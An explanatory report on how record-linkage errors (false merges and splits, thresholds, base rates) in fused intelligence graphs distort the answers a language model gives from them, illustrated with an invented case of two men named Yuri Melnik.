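# Record linkage errors in intelligence graphs and their effect on language model answers

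## How records become a graph that a language model answers from

Record linkage, also called entity resolution or entity matching, is the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same real person or thing. Census offices use it to count each resident once, and hospitals use it to follow a patient from one admission to the next. Police, border and intelligence agencies use it to connect what their separate databases hold about a person. Joining records from several databases produces a fused graph, in which each node stands for one person, thing or event, and each line between two nodes stands for a relationship, such as a shared address. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025) describes commercial software that builds such graphs for police and security agencies. An analyst can question the graph through a language model, the kind of AI system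 behind chatbots, and get an answer in plain English.

The model answers using only the graph, so if the joining step has put two men into one node, the model treats them as one person.

In an invented example, two men named Yuri Melnik live in Hamburg and were both born in 1984. One is an engineer with a clean travel record, and the other is an arms broker on a watchlist. Official databases hold five records about them.

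| Record | Source | Name | Date of birth | Other contents | Whose it really is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Visa application | Yuri Melnik | 12 March 1984 | Hamburg; passport ending 417; works for a pump maker | Engineer |
| R2 | Border crossing | MELNIK YURI | 12/03/84 | Passport ending 417; travelled with Anna Brandt | Engineer |
| R3 | Police report | Y. Melnik | 1984 | Hamburg; in a car with Oleg Tarasenko | Broker |
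| R4 | Watchlist entry | Yuriy Melnyk | 1984 | Suspected arms broker; associate Oleg Tarasenko | Broker |
| R5 | Company register | Jurij Melnyk | 7 June 1948 | Runs a warehouse firm with Pavel Horak | Broker |

The clerk who typed R5 swapped two digits of the broker's birth year. When the engineer later lands at an airport, an analyst asks a language model, "Who is this man connected to?" Based on these records, the right answer is only his travelling companion, Anna Brandt.

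### Why agencies join records at all

An agency that never joined records would never confuse the two Melniks, but it would also miss important connections. The standard example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry that reported in 2004, reconstructed what the government already held on two of the hijackers. In late 1999 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was analysing messages associated with men it knew as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. A search of its own database would have turned up enough to suggest that Nawaf was Nawaf al Hazmi. A State Department search for that name would then have shown that he had been issued a US visa in the same city, and on almost the same day, as Khalid al Mihdhar. Nobody asked for either search, and both men flew to Los Angeles in January 2000.

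The commission wrote that the government had "a weak system for processing and using what it has", and it recommended databases that officials could search across agencies. But it thought that watchlisting the two men would probably not have stopped the attacks by itself, since al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country.

A smaller failure of the same kind came eight years later. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on 25 December 2009. In its review of the attempt, the White House (2010) found that a misspelling of his name had at first led the State Department to believe, wrongly, that he had no valid US visa. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), a "fuzzy" search, which tolerates differences in spelling, or a search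 on his passport number would probably have found the visa. Finding it might not have kept him off the flight, because the White House judged that officials would have revoked the visa only if analysts had first connected enough other intelligence to watchlist him. The review also found that the relevant analysts had access to the information they needed, but nobody connected it.

Inquiries like these follow attacks, so they document missed links much better than wrong ones. The 9/11 Commission does record one case in which two people were nearly treated as one. In December 2000 the CIA's Bin Ladin unit speculated that Khalid al Mihdhar and "Khallad", a planner of the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, were the same man. A source who knew Khallad then looked at two surveillance photographs from a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. He did not recognise Mihdhar in one, and he was 90 percent certain that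 the other showed Khallad. They were therefore two men who had attended the same meeting. Had the CIA treated them as one person, it would also have lost the connection between them.

### From five records to three links

Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe the usual order of work as aligning the fields, choosing which pairs to compare, linking, and then merging. Aligning means splitting each record into common fields and rewriting the contents in a standard form. Software turns Yuriy and Jurij into "yuri" and Melnyk into "melnik". It reads 12/03/84 as 12 March, although an American official would have meant 3 December. Unless the system also stores the raw text, this step erases the original spelling and any sign that the date was ambiguous.

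The next step is blocking, which means choosing which pairs of records to compare. Five records make ten pairs, but a million make about 500 billion. Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution*, describe blocking as restricting comparison to the pairs more likely to match. In the simplest version, the software compares two records only if they agree exactly on certain fields, such as sex and year of birth. Any two records in different blocks automatically count as a non-match. Binette and Steorts point out that this amounts to assuming those fields contain no errors.

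Blocking the Melnik records by birth year puts R1 to R4 in one block, which gives six pairs to compare. R5 goes into the 1948 block. The system therefore never scores R5 against R4, and a reviewer who later goes through the borderline pairs will not find this one among them.

For each remaining pair the system computes a match score, a number that says how strongly two records seem to agree. (Some systems use fixed rules instead, and some a trained classifier, but they too must decide how much agreement is enough.) Suppose a shared surname earns 3 points, a shared first name 2 or a matching initial 1, a shared birth year 2, a shared city 2, a shared associate 4 and a shared passport number 8. Blank fields earn nothing and cost nothing. Then the pairs come out as follows:

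| Pair | Score | Same man? |
|---|---|---|
| R1–R2 | 15 | Yes |
| R3–R4 | 10 | Yes |
| R1–R3 | 8 | No |
| R1–R4 | 7 | No |
| R2–R4 | 7 | No |
| R2–R3 | 6 | No |

The score does not show which fields matched. R1 and R3 score 8 by matching on a surname, an initial, a year and a large city, but a matching passport number alone would also have scored 8.

The linkage threshold is the match score above which a system treats two records as the same. At a threshold of 7, the system here links R1–R2, R3–R4 and, wrongly, R1–R3. A higher threshold would have avoided the wrong link but might have missed true ones elsewhere. Once the threshold is applied, a pair that scored 15 and a pair that scored 8 are both recorded only as links. In *Quality assessment in data linkage*, guidance published by the UK government, Doidge, Christen and Harron recommend that when one set of links has to serve many purposes,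 the people doing the linking keep the uncertain links and pass on the scores, so that each user can choose how much error to accept.

Precision, the share of declared matches that are true, is two out of three. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, is two out of four, since there are four true pairs (R1–R2 and the three pairs among the broker's records). Unlike recall, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of compared pairs that truly match. The base rate is two in six here, but it is far lower in a real database, where nearly every comparison is between records of different people.

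### From three links to one node

Each link joins only two records, so the system groups linked records into clusters, each meant to represent one person. The common method assumes that if R1 is the same man as R3, and R3 is the same man as R4, then R1 is the same man as R4. It therefore puts R1 and R4 together, even though that pair scored 7 and fell below the threshold. All four records now form one cluster of six pairs, only two of which are true, so a single wrong link has cut precision from two thirds to one third.

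Binette and Steorts describe another method, correlation clustering, which looks for the grouping that keeps the most links inside clusters and the most non-links between them. On R1 to R4, it would have correctly separated the two men, because separating them satisfies five of the six pairwise decisions and lumping them together satisfies three. Finding the best grouping exactly is computationally intractable on large data, so practical systems approximate it.

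The cluster of R1 to R4 is a false merge, in which records of two different people are joined as one. R5, left on its own, is half of a false split, in which records of one person are kept as two or more. False merges tend to happen when people share identifiers or when identifiers are too weak to tell people apart. Doidge and colleagues attribute false splits to recording errors, missing data and real changes over time, such as a new address. In the Melniks' case, a coincidence caused the false merge and a mistake in the data caused the false split.

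The US Justice Department's inspector general and its counterparts at other agencies reviewed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and their report includes a real example of a false split (DOJ OIG, 2014). Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two bombers, had five records in the border agency's database. Four came from his watchlist entry and combined two versions of his surname with two birth years. The fifth came from an FBI-led task force that had assessed him earlier, and its surname and date of birth both differed from those in the other four. The split's effect is less clear. Officers did not pull Tsarnaev aside when he flew back from Russia in July 2012, but the review attributed this to border procedures and to a setting that had stopped the task force's record from displaying.

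Merging then turns each cluster into one node. In business computing, *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes the standard pieces: a single "golden" record for each entity, rules for choosing which source supplies each field, and a cross-reference from the golden record back to its sources. The cross-reference is a form of provenance, the record of which source each fact came from and why the system joined the records.

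For the Melniks, a rule that prefers complete dates to partial ones would keep 12 March 1984. The merged node has the engineer's date of birth, passport and employer, the broker's watchlist status, and both men's associates. It looks better documented than any of the records it came from. The wrong link between R1 and R3 no longer appears in it, because the merge left only one node.

Systems built for language models can lose track of where information came from even faster. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied graphs that language models extract from documents. Their direct merging method keeps one randomly chosen node from each cluster, adds the other nodes' descriptions and relationships to it, and summarises the combined description if it grows too long. They also tested keeping the nodes separate and adding links that mark them as synonyms. This preserves the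 original nodes, which leaves a chance of undoing a mistake, but the graph stays large and repetitive.

### Two ways for a model to use the graph

Graph retrieval, often called GraphRAG, means selecting parts of a graph and giving them to a language model as the basis for its answer. In the process Zheng and colleagues describe, software takes the user's question, fetches relevant content from the graph, adds it to the question and gives the combined text to the model. Systems differ in how they fetch content. Some search for entities and relationships by keyword, some rank nodes by how well connected they are, and some supply model-written summaries of whole neighbourhoods of the graph. In each case, the model cannot use anything in the graph that the software leaves out.

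For the analyst's question, the model might receive a few lines of text: Yuri Melnik, born 12 March 1984, watchlisted, associate of Oleg Tarasenko, travelled with Anna Brandt. The text omits the match score of 8 and the fact that Tarasenko came from a police report with only an initial and a birth year. The model answers that the man at the airport is connected to Tarasenko and Brandt. This attributes the arms broker's associate to the engineer and makes it appear that Brandt travelled with a suspected arms broker.

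The model can also write a database query. It translates the question into a formal request, such as "return every person one step away from node 5521", the database runs it, and the model puts the results into words. After a false merge, even a correct query can return Tarasenko, because node 5521 contains both men. If a user asks how many companies the broker runs, the database returns zero because a false split has left the warehouse firm attached to a separate node. The model then answers "none", which a reader could mistake for a finding.

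Retrieval by text similarity may return both "Yuriy Melnyk" and "Jurij Melnyk", and the model could then point out that they might be one man. A query on a single node number returns only one of the two nodes, so the model can't notice the split. Neither route helps much with a false merge unless it also returns the provenance.

Faithfulness is how well an answer agrees with the material the model was given, whether or not that material is true. The answer about Tarasenko is entirely faithful, so it would pass a model-level evaluation, which tests the model's answers while taking the data as given. Catching the error requires a system-level evaluation, which tests the whole chain, from source records to final answer, against facts from outside the graph, such as the engineer's fingerprints or details the pump maker confirms by phone.

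### Watchlist errors that are not linkage errors

An officer who stops the engineer as the watchlisted broker has made a misidentification, a linkage error that matches someone who is not on a watchlist to someone who is. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, uses the word only for people whom a screening agency first matches to a listed name and then clears after closer examination.

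A mistaken listing is a watchlist entry that points to the right person but should not exist. GAO includes both people who should never have been listed and people who no longer belong on the list. If the case against the broker rested on an informant who later admitted making it up, every link from R4 to the broker would still be correct. Changing the threshold would not help him, because the entry itself is wrong and somebody has to remove it. The engineer, by contrast, cannot get his name taken off the list, because the name on it belongs to another man.

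A mistaken watchlist entry and an entry attached to the wrong person need different repairs, but they spread in the same way. The US watchlist takes in records from a classified database and, as DOJ OIG describes, exports them to several unclassified ones that border and visa officials use. Any of these copies can be attached to a node, retrieved as text and repeated in an answer. The word "watchlisted" then looks the same whether the entry is sound or contains either error.

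A graph can also contain a person's false-positive history, which is the stored record of past hits that were wrong, with or without a note that officials cleared them. According to GAO, the US border agency began annotating its database in February 2006 so that travellers whom officers had stopped over a similar name would not face intensive screening again unless new data justified it. If another agency copies the record of the engineer's stop without that note, its graph will show a possible watchlist match with no outcome, and a language model asked about him can report it that way.

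## How thresholds and base rates decide which links are wrong

The points that put the two Melniks in one node, such as 3 for a surname and 8 for a passport number, were invented. Systems that score pairs of records usually estimate their points from data. The standard method comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) and still underlies software such as Splink, a free program from the UK Ministry of Justice.

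Fellegi and Sunter, of Canada's national statistics office, formalized mathematically a procedure that Newcombe and colleagues had used in 1959 to link marriage and birth records. According to Binette and Steorts, the 1959 procedure found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. But Newcombe could compare the surnames, initials and birthplaces of both husband and wife, which is far more information than a police report with one initial and a birth year provides.

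### What a match score measures

The method needs two probabilities for every field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people move or change their names. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. MoJ Analytical Services' *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide for Splink users, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For example, clerks rarely get a person's sex wrong, but two strangers share it about half the time, so agreement on sex is weak evidence of a match.

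Agreement on a field is m/u times as likely for a true match as for records of two different people. If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u), so each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. If the field disagrees, its weight is log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. In the table below, the surname's u comes from the Splink guide, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
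|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.005 | 180 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | +5.6 | −4.3 |

If the fields are independent, their ratios multiply, so their weights add. Two records that agree on all three fields have a combined ratio of 180 × 90 × 47.5, or about 770,000, which gives a score of about 19.6.

A shared rare name is stronger evidence of a match than a shared common one, and Fellegi and Sunter built this into their weights. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage*, Asher, Resnick and colleagues (2020) compare the first names Jane, which about 413,000 people in the United States have, and Jana, which about 51,000 have. Two strangers are about eight times as likely to share the name Jane by chance, so agreement on Jana adds about three more points to the weight than agreement on Jane.

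These frequencies have to come from the right population. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from a large population to be used on smaller files only if a person's chance of being in the files does not depend on the values in the fields compared. A watchlist that draws heavily on a few countries breaks this condition. A surname that is rare in the general population may be common both on the list and among the travellers an agency checks against it. Weights from the general population would then overstate the evidence from a shared surname.

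### Two thresholds and a pile for reviewers

Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, the software links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and passes the "possible links" in between to human reviewers, a step known as clerical review. The user sets in advance the share of non-matching pairs that the software may link and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given fields and error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for reviewers.

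The proof assumes a fixed allowance for false links. Linking every pair with a certain pattern of agreement uses up some of that allowance, in proportion to u, and links some true matches, in proportion to m. Linking patterns in order from highest m/u to lowest therefore links the most true matches for a given allowance. The same argument applies to rejections, starting from the lowest ratio. If the user tolerates enough error, the two thresholds meet and no pairs are left to review. The single linkage threshold in the Melnik example is this special case.

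Agencies have a strong reason to let the thresholds meet, because review is slow. Christen and Goiser, in *Assessing Deduplication and Data Linkage Quality*, point out that linking files with millions of records can leave tens or even hundreds of thousands of pairs between the thresholds. Doidge and colleagues note that reviewers outperform the software only if they have extra information, such as the original handwritten form. Reviewers also mostly see pairs that scored above the threshold or just below it, so they are better placed to catch false links than missed ones.

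In *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (2022), Gross and Mueller-Smith had three research assistants label 5,000 pairs of Texas criminal justice records and checked the labels against fingerprints. The assistants were too reluctant to declare matches, and they gave similar names too much weight compared with similar dates of birth.

The theorem does not settle where the thresholds go in practice. When the US Census Bureau matched the 1990 census to a follow-up survey, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. According to Binette and Steorts, people improvise like this partly because the error rates fixed in the theory do not hold on real data.

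### When agreement on everything is a coin toss

A ratio of 770,000 sounds conclusive. But it is not the probability that two records match, because that also depends on the base rate.

Suppose an agency searches for one man in a database of a million people that includes him once. Each of the 999,999 others has a chance of 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in a million, of agreeing with his record on surname, first name and birth year, so on average one wrong person agrees on all three. The right man's record agrees on all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 77 percent, because clerks make mistakes. On average, then, there are 0.77 right records for every wrong one, and the chance that a fully agreeing record is the right man's is 0.77/1.77, or about 43 percent.

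Splink does the same calculation by treating the base rate as a starting weight. A base rate of one in a million gives a starting weight of −19.9. The three fields add 19.6, which brings the total to −0.3. At zero, a match and a non-match would be equally likely.

Small changes in the evidence change this result a lot. If one person in twenty has the surname, u rises to 0.05, ten wrong people agree on every field, and the chance of a true match falls to about 7 percent. Comparing full dates of birth instead of birth years raises the chance. The Splink guide gives the probability that two strangers share a date of birth as about one in 10,000, for a population whose ages span 30 years, and suggests an m of 0.98. With those figures, the chance of a true match rises to 99 percent for the rarer surname and 94 percent for the common one. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the man is in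 the database, the original 43 percent drops to 28 percent.

Some software leaves the base rate out. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for the matching program MDMbox, gives a formula that turns the total weight into a score between 0 and 1 as if a match and a non-match were equally likely beforehand. The company tells users to treat the score as a ranking, since it can be far too high as a probability. The pair with a 43 percent chance of being a true match scores 0.999999, and the pair with a 7 percent chance scores 0.99999.

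Fellegi and Sunter's theorem does not limit the share of links that are false, which is the number an analyst looking at a link needs. They note that the base rate does not appear in the theorem's statement or proof, because both of its error rates are conditional on whether a pair truly matches. The first is the share of non-matching pairs that the software links, and it can be tiny even when a large share of the links are false.

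A second threshold, on the gap between the best candidate and the next best, can prevent some false matches. The Ministry of Justice's address-matching tool can apply one because, as MoJ Analytical Services' *Choosing a matching threshold* explains, false matches often come from near ties. This would catch many of the common-surname cases, in which about ten wrong people tie for first place. It doesn't help when the only plausible candidate in the database is the wrong person.

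Watchlist screening has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a border agency screens a million people, of whom 100 are on the list. Its system finds 99 percent of the listed people and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else. It produces 99 true hits and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9 percent of hits are correct. Perfect recall would add just one true hit. To make half the hits correct, the agency would have to cut the false match rate tenfold.

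The false match rate also depends on the length of the list. With 100 entries, a rate of 0.1 percent per traveller means that about one in 100,000 comparisons between a traveller and an entry produces a false match. If the list grew to 10,000 entries and each comparison stayed equally reliable and independent, the system would wrongly match almost one traveller in ten. False matches also affect some people far more than others. A man who shares his name and birth year with a listed person will match on every trip, while most other travellers never will.

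### Accuracy improves as the links get worse

Suppose two agencies each hold one record on the same set of people, and their software links two records whenever surname, first name and birth year all agree. Even in this favourable case, where everybody has a match, *n* people produce *n* − 1 non-matching pairs for every matching one, as *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) points out. Using the values of m and u from above, the results depend heavily on *n*:

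| People in each file | True links | False links | Precision | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,695 | 100 | 99% | 99.99760% |
| 100,000 | 76,950 | 10,000 | 88% | 99.99967% |
| 1 million | 769,500 | 1 million | 43% | 99.99988% |
| 10 million | 7.7 million | 100 million | 7% | 99.99990% |

The rule and the data quality are the same in every row. True matches grow in proportion to the number of people, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, and false links grow in proportion to the pairs. A threshold tested on one regional database can therefore fail once the agency adds a national one.

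Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the software classifies correctly, rises down the table while precision falls sharply. Almost every pair is an obvious non-match, and each one the software rejects counts as a correct classification. Christen and Goiser give an example with 5 million hospital patients and 1 million people in car accidents, 700,000 of whom are in both files. Their hypothetical software declares 900,000 links, 250,000 of them false, and misses 50,000 true matches. Its accuracy is 99.999994 percent and its precision is 72 percent. A program that linked nothing would be 99.999986 percent accurate.

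The false positive rate, the share of non-matching pairs that the software links, is no better a guide, because it is one in a million in every row of the table. Christen and Goiser advise against any measure that counts correctly rejected pairs, and *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that such measures give overly optimistic results on large databases.

Precision avoids this fault, but testers usually measure it on a sample, where it can be too high. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022), a study of inventors' names on US patents, explains that a random sample of people leaves out most of the namesakes who cause false links in the full database. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) says that precision on benchmark datasets is often close to 1 even when precision on the whole database is much lower. In the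 table, an agency that tested its rule on 10,000 people would report 99 percent precision but get only 7 percent on 10 million.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F-measure, which is their harmonic mean. Christen and Goiser recommended graphs of it. But Christen later showed, with the statistician David Hand, that it is unsuitable for comparing linkage systems because its value depends on how many pairs each system links. Doidge, Christen and colleagues now advise against using it.

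Gross and Mueller-Smith's Texas files contain about 2 trillion possible pairs and 668,620 true matches, a base rate of one in 3 million. Blocking cut the pairs to 17.6 million and kept 636,409 of the matches, which raised the base rate to one in 28. However, the remaining pairs already agree on the fields used for blocking. Software that starts from one in 28 and then awards full points for agreement on those fields counts the same evidence twice.

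### When fields agree for the same reason

Adding weights is valid only if the fields are independent among pairs of records that match and among pairs that don't. For example, when two records belong to different people, a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely.

Asher and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The records of two different women named Mary agree on first name by chance, and they almost certainly agree on sex as well. A system that assumes independence adds about one point for the agreement on sex, although it provides almost no evidence beyond the agreement on name. That extra point would raise the 43 percent in the earlier example to about 61 percent.

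Families are a worse source of false links because relatives share so many details. Twins may have the same date of birth, postcode and sex, and Doidge and colleagues warn that this makes English hospital records without a patient number more prone to false links. In an intelligence graph, two brothers who share a flat have the same surname, the same address and many of the same associates. The software would count these as three separate pieces of evidence that the brothers are one person, although their family tie explains all three.

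Fellegi and Sunter knew that the independence assumption was doubtful, but they believed that linkage would be "quite robust" if the files contained enough identifying information. Later work largely supports both their claim and its condition. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison in which the standard model was about as accurate as models that allow for dependence when the fields distinguished people well, but less accurate when the fields were weaker. The assumption therefore does the most harm when records contain only partial names and birth years.

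A linkage model can relax the assumption that fields agree independently of one another. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) plotted which fields in a county health department's patient registry agreed together more often than independence would predict, and added terms for those fields to the model. The revised model fitted the data better.

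Doidge and colleagues report that even a wrong model ranks pairs fairly well, but that match probabilities need stronger assumptions. In *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018) simulated merging a file of 1,000 voters with one of 100,000, with 5 percent of the data missing. They accepted only links that the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. When 200 of the 1,000 voters were in the larger file, the model estimated that 0.2 percent of its links were false, but 13 percent actually were. When 800 were in it, 0.4 percent of the links were false.

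The model was most overconfident when true matches were scarce, as they normally are in watchlist screening. Enamorado and colleagues judge that their method controls errors well overall, and they found that models allowing for dependence gave more accurate estimates even when the files had few people in common.

### One false link can join everything

A person in a fused graph may have dozens of records, and a single false link between two people's records connects both groups. If one person has 5 records and another has 8, all correctly grouped, there are 5 × 8 = 40 pairs with one record from each person. If each pair has a 0.5 percent chance of a false link, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false link is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. For people with 20 and 30 records, there are 600 such pairs, and the probability is about 95 percent.

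*New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) calls the independence assumption untenable, strictly speaking, because the results of some comparisons often determine the results of others. If all five of one man's records have the same name and birth year, they will tend to agree with the other man's records together or not at all. Without the assumption, the probability of at least one error among the 40 pairs lies somewhere between 0.5 percent, if the pairs are always wrong together, and 20 percent, if no two ever are. The true figure depends on how varied the records are. Aliases, misspellings and partial dates create more variants of each person's details, and any variant may resemble somebody else's.

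According to MoJ Analytical Services' *Methods in Linker.clustering*, Splink chains links together as in the Melnik example, so one false link joins the two groups into a single cluster of 13 records. That cluster contains 78 pairs, of which 38 are true and 40 are false. The one false link among 39 therefore cuts precision from 97 percent to 49 percent.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule does not prevent this, because it judges each pair separately. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that the rule can produce chains of links even when each person should have at most one record per file and the user fits the model with that restriction. Correlation clustering would have kept the Melniks apart, but it also starts from the pair scores, so it helps less when a namesake's records agree with many of the other man's.

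### Setting thresholds by cost

A threshold implies a judgment about which error is worse. Let F be the harm from a false link, M the harm from a missed one, and p the probability that two records match. Linking them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and keeping them apart has an expected harm of p × M. Linking does less expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent.

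Tepping, in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), applied this reasoning to a magazine publisher's subscription list. The publisher's staff put the cost of a false link at $6.01 and of a missed one at $2.59, which by the formula gives a threshold of 70 percent. But Tepping also allowed for provisional decisions, in which the publisher acts on its best guess while it looks for more information. With those included, the cheapest policy had four bands:

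| Probability of a match | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 92% | Link |
| 64% to 92% | Link for now, and seek more information |
| 19% to 64% | Keep apart for now, and seek more information |
| Below 19% | Keep apart |

On a sample of about 192,000 pairs, Tepping estimated that these rules would cut the cost of errors and checks from about $1,800, under rules the publisher had worked out by intuition, to $950. The saving is only approximate because the costs were tentative and human judges had decided which pairs truly matched. But for a wide range of probabilities, the best decision was to keep the question open, which is no longer possible once a graph has merged two records into one node.

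Fellegi and Sunter also suggest choosing error rates by how serious each kind of error is, which makes the base rate matter again. The same score implies a different probability of a match in a different database, so a threshold chosen this way has to change when the database grows.

The threshold also has to change with how the link will be used. If an investigator wants leads on an arms broker and considers a missed link 20 times as bad as a false one, the formula gives a threshold of about 5 percent. An officer deciding whether to stop a man from boarding might reverse the ratio, which gives 95 percent. In a database of a million people with one true match, these thresholds correspond to scores of 15.6 and 24.3. The pair with a 43 percent chance of being a true match is a good lead, but far too weak to justify keeping someone off a plane. In public health, Doidge and colleagues would likewise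 favour recall when tracing people exposed to an infection and precision when contacting patients about a sensitive condition.

A fused graph with one threshold cannot suit both the investigator and the officer. With the investigator's threshold, the officer gets leads that look like established facts. The investigator would lose most of the weak connections the agency built the graph to find if it used the officer's threshold instead. Giving users the scores solves this only if the software does not merge the records first.

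Estimates of the harm from each kind of error depend on who makes them. Tepping's publisher bore the losses from both kinds in its own subscriptions business. At a border, the agency answers for missing a listed man, while much of the harm from a false match falls on the traveller. An agency that counts only the harm to itself will set the threshold too low. Counting each false link as a single error also makes the threshold too low, because a false link between clusters of 5 and 8 records creates 40 false pairs. Joining two large clusters should therefore require stronger evidence than joining two single records.

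## How a wrong link changes the graph and the answer

We can trace how one wrong link spreads through a graph and into an answer using only arithmetic and logic. This account is theoretical, and the measurements that support it come mostly from networks of scientists, inventors and office workers, whose identities researchers can check. Those measurements may only partly apply to intelligence graphs.

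In the Melnik example, one wrong link joined an engineer to an arms broker of the same name, and a typing error left the broker's warehouse firm on a separate node. Suppose the agency has since added records. The engineer has 12 contacts, including Anna Brandt. The broker has 9 on the merged node, including Oleg Tarasenko, and 4 on the warehouse node, including Pavel Horak. The three lists do not overlap, and nobody on one list has a tie to anybody on another except through the broker.

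### One merge and 108 false connections

The wrong link gives each man the other's contacts. Each of the engineer's 12 contacts now appears two steps away from each of the broker's 9, which creates 12 × 9 = 108 false connections. For example, Brandt, who once travelled with the engineer, appears to share an acquaintance with Tarasenko. The node also has 102 true two-step connections, 66 among the engineer's contacts and 36 among the broker's, so more than half of the two-step connections through it are false.

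The number of false connections grows quickly with distance. If every contact has 10 further acquaintances, none of them shared, the merge also creates 2,160 false three-step connections and 10,800 false four-step ones.

This arithmetic assumes that the two men have no contacts in common, which is usually true of scientists with similar names. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) reports that treating authors with the same surname and first initial as one person removed only about 1.2 percent of co-author links. Merging authors removes a link when they share a co-author, so few of the merged authors shared one.

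Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, describe two researchers, Julia A. Kenniston and Jon A. Kenniston, who had no co-authors in common. Merged as "J. A. Kenniston", they became the only link between two unrelated research groups. Fegley and Torvik then merged everyone with the same surname and initials in two large databases. In biomedicine, the average shortest path between two authors fell from 5.9 steps to 4.5. Among inventors on US patents, it fell from 13.0 to 6.4, and the share of inventors in the largest connected group rose from 46 to 74 percent. No agency would merge people this freely, but relatively few of the merges caused 80 percent of the change in path length.

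A false merge can also cause more merges. Many systems count a shared associate as evidence that two records match, and a third Yuri Melnik is more likely to share an associate with a node that has 21 contacts. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (Velden, Haque and Lagoze, 2011) describes how this evidence can be circular. If two papers by "H. Lee" both have a co-author named Li, that suggests one H. Lee only if both Lis are the same person. Software can also make further merges automatically. OpenSanctions, a project that combines sanctions lists and other watchlists from 45 jurisdictions, links people to the political posts they have held. When its analysts merge two people, the software also merges their records of holding the same post (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026, *OpenSanctions Pairs*).

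### How a split becomes "no connection found"

An analyst asks how Tarasenko is connected to Horak. Both know the broker, but Tarasenko is attached to the merged node and Horak to the warehouse node, so the search returns nothing. The split hides 9 × 4 = 36 connections of this kind. The model outputs "no connection found", as it would if the two men had no acquaintance in common.

A search that finds no path is evidence against a connection but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a real path would run through three people, and the system has a 90 percent chance of joining each one's records correctly. The graph would then contain the complete path with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent. An analyst who thought a connection 20 percent likely before the search should lower that to about 6 percent after finding no path, assuming the graph contains no false paths.

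Fegley and Torvik found that false splits distorted their networks much less than false merges. People have fewer name spellings than namesakes, and the two halves of a split person usually stay close together in the network. For example, a missing middle initial split Monika J. Hjortaas in two, but both halves shared a co-author, so a path still connected them.

That reassurance is weaker for people who hide. Someone who uses one name for smuggling and another for a warehouse business may have two sets of contacts who never meet, and treating the names as two people disconnects those sets in the graph. Splits can also do considerable harm in ordinary data. *ALFAA* (2019) describes a network of about 16,000 author identities on OpenStack, an open-source software project. Joining the identities that belonged to the same developer changed who ranked as important. The correlations between the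 old and new rankings were 0.84 to 0.87, and earlier work treats anything below 0.95 as a major disruption.

Which error dominates depends on how the graph was made. Matching on surnames and initials makes networks look too tightly connected. Extraction from text can do the opposite. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) had seven language models from 2024 or earlier extract club memberships from scanned social registers. Misspelled names became new people, and the graphs broke into too many pieces. Even the most accurate graphs had 47 percent too many separate pieces on average, although most other measures were off by less than 8 percent. In the extreme case, a system never joins mentions from different passages, so its graph has no connections between passages. Zheng and colleagues prove that graph retrieval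 then has no advantage over ordinary text retrieval.

### Which questions suffer most

The two errors damage some questions more than others. The table takes each error on its own.

| Type of question | After the false merge | After the false split | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lookup: "Who employs him?" | May name the other man's employer | May find no employer | Merge |
| Counting: "How many contacts does he have?" | 21 for the engineer, who has 12 | 9 for the broker, who has 13 | Either |
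| Path finding: "How do these two know each other?" | Finds false shortcuts | Misses true paths | Merge when looking for suspects, split when ruling them out |
| Ranking by centrality: "Who holds this network together?" | Moves merged people up | Moves real go-betweens down | Merge |
| Summary: "Who is Yuri Melnik?" | Combines two lives into one | Leaves out part of a life | Merge |

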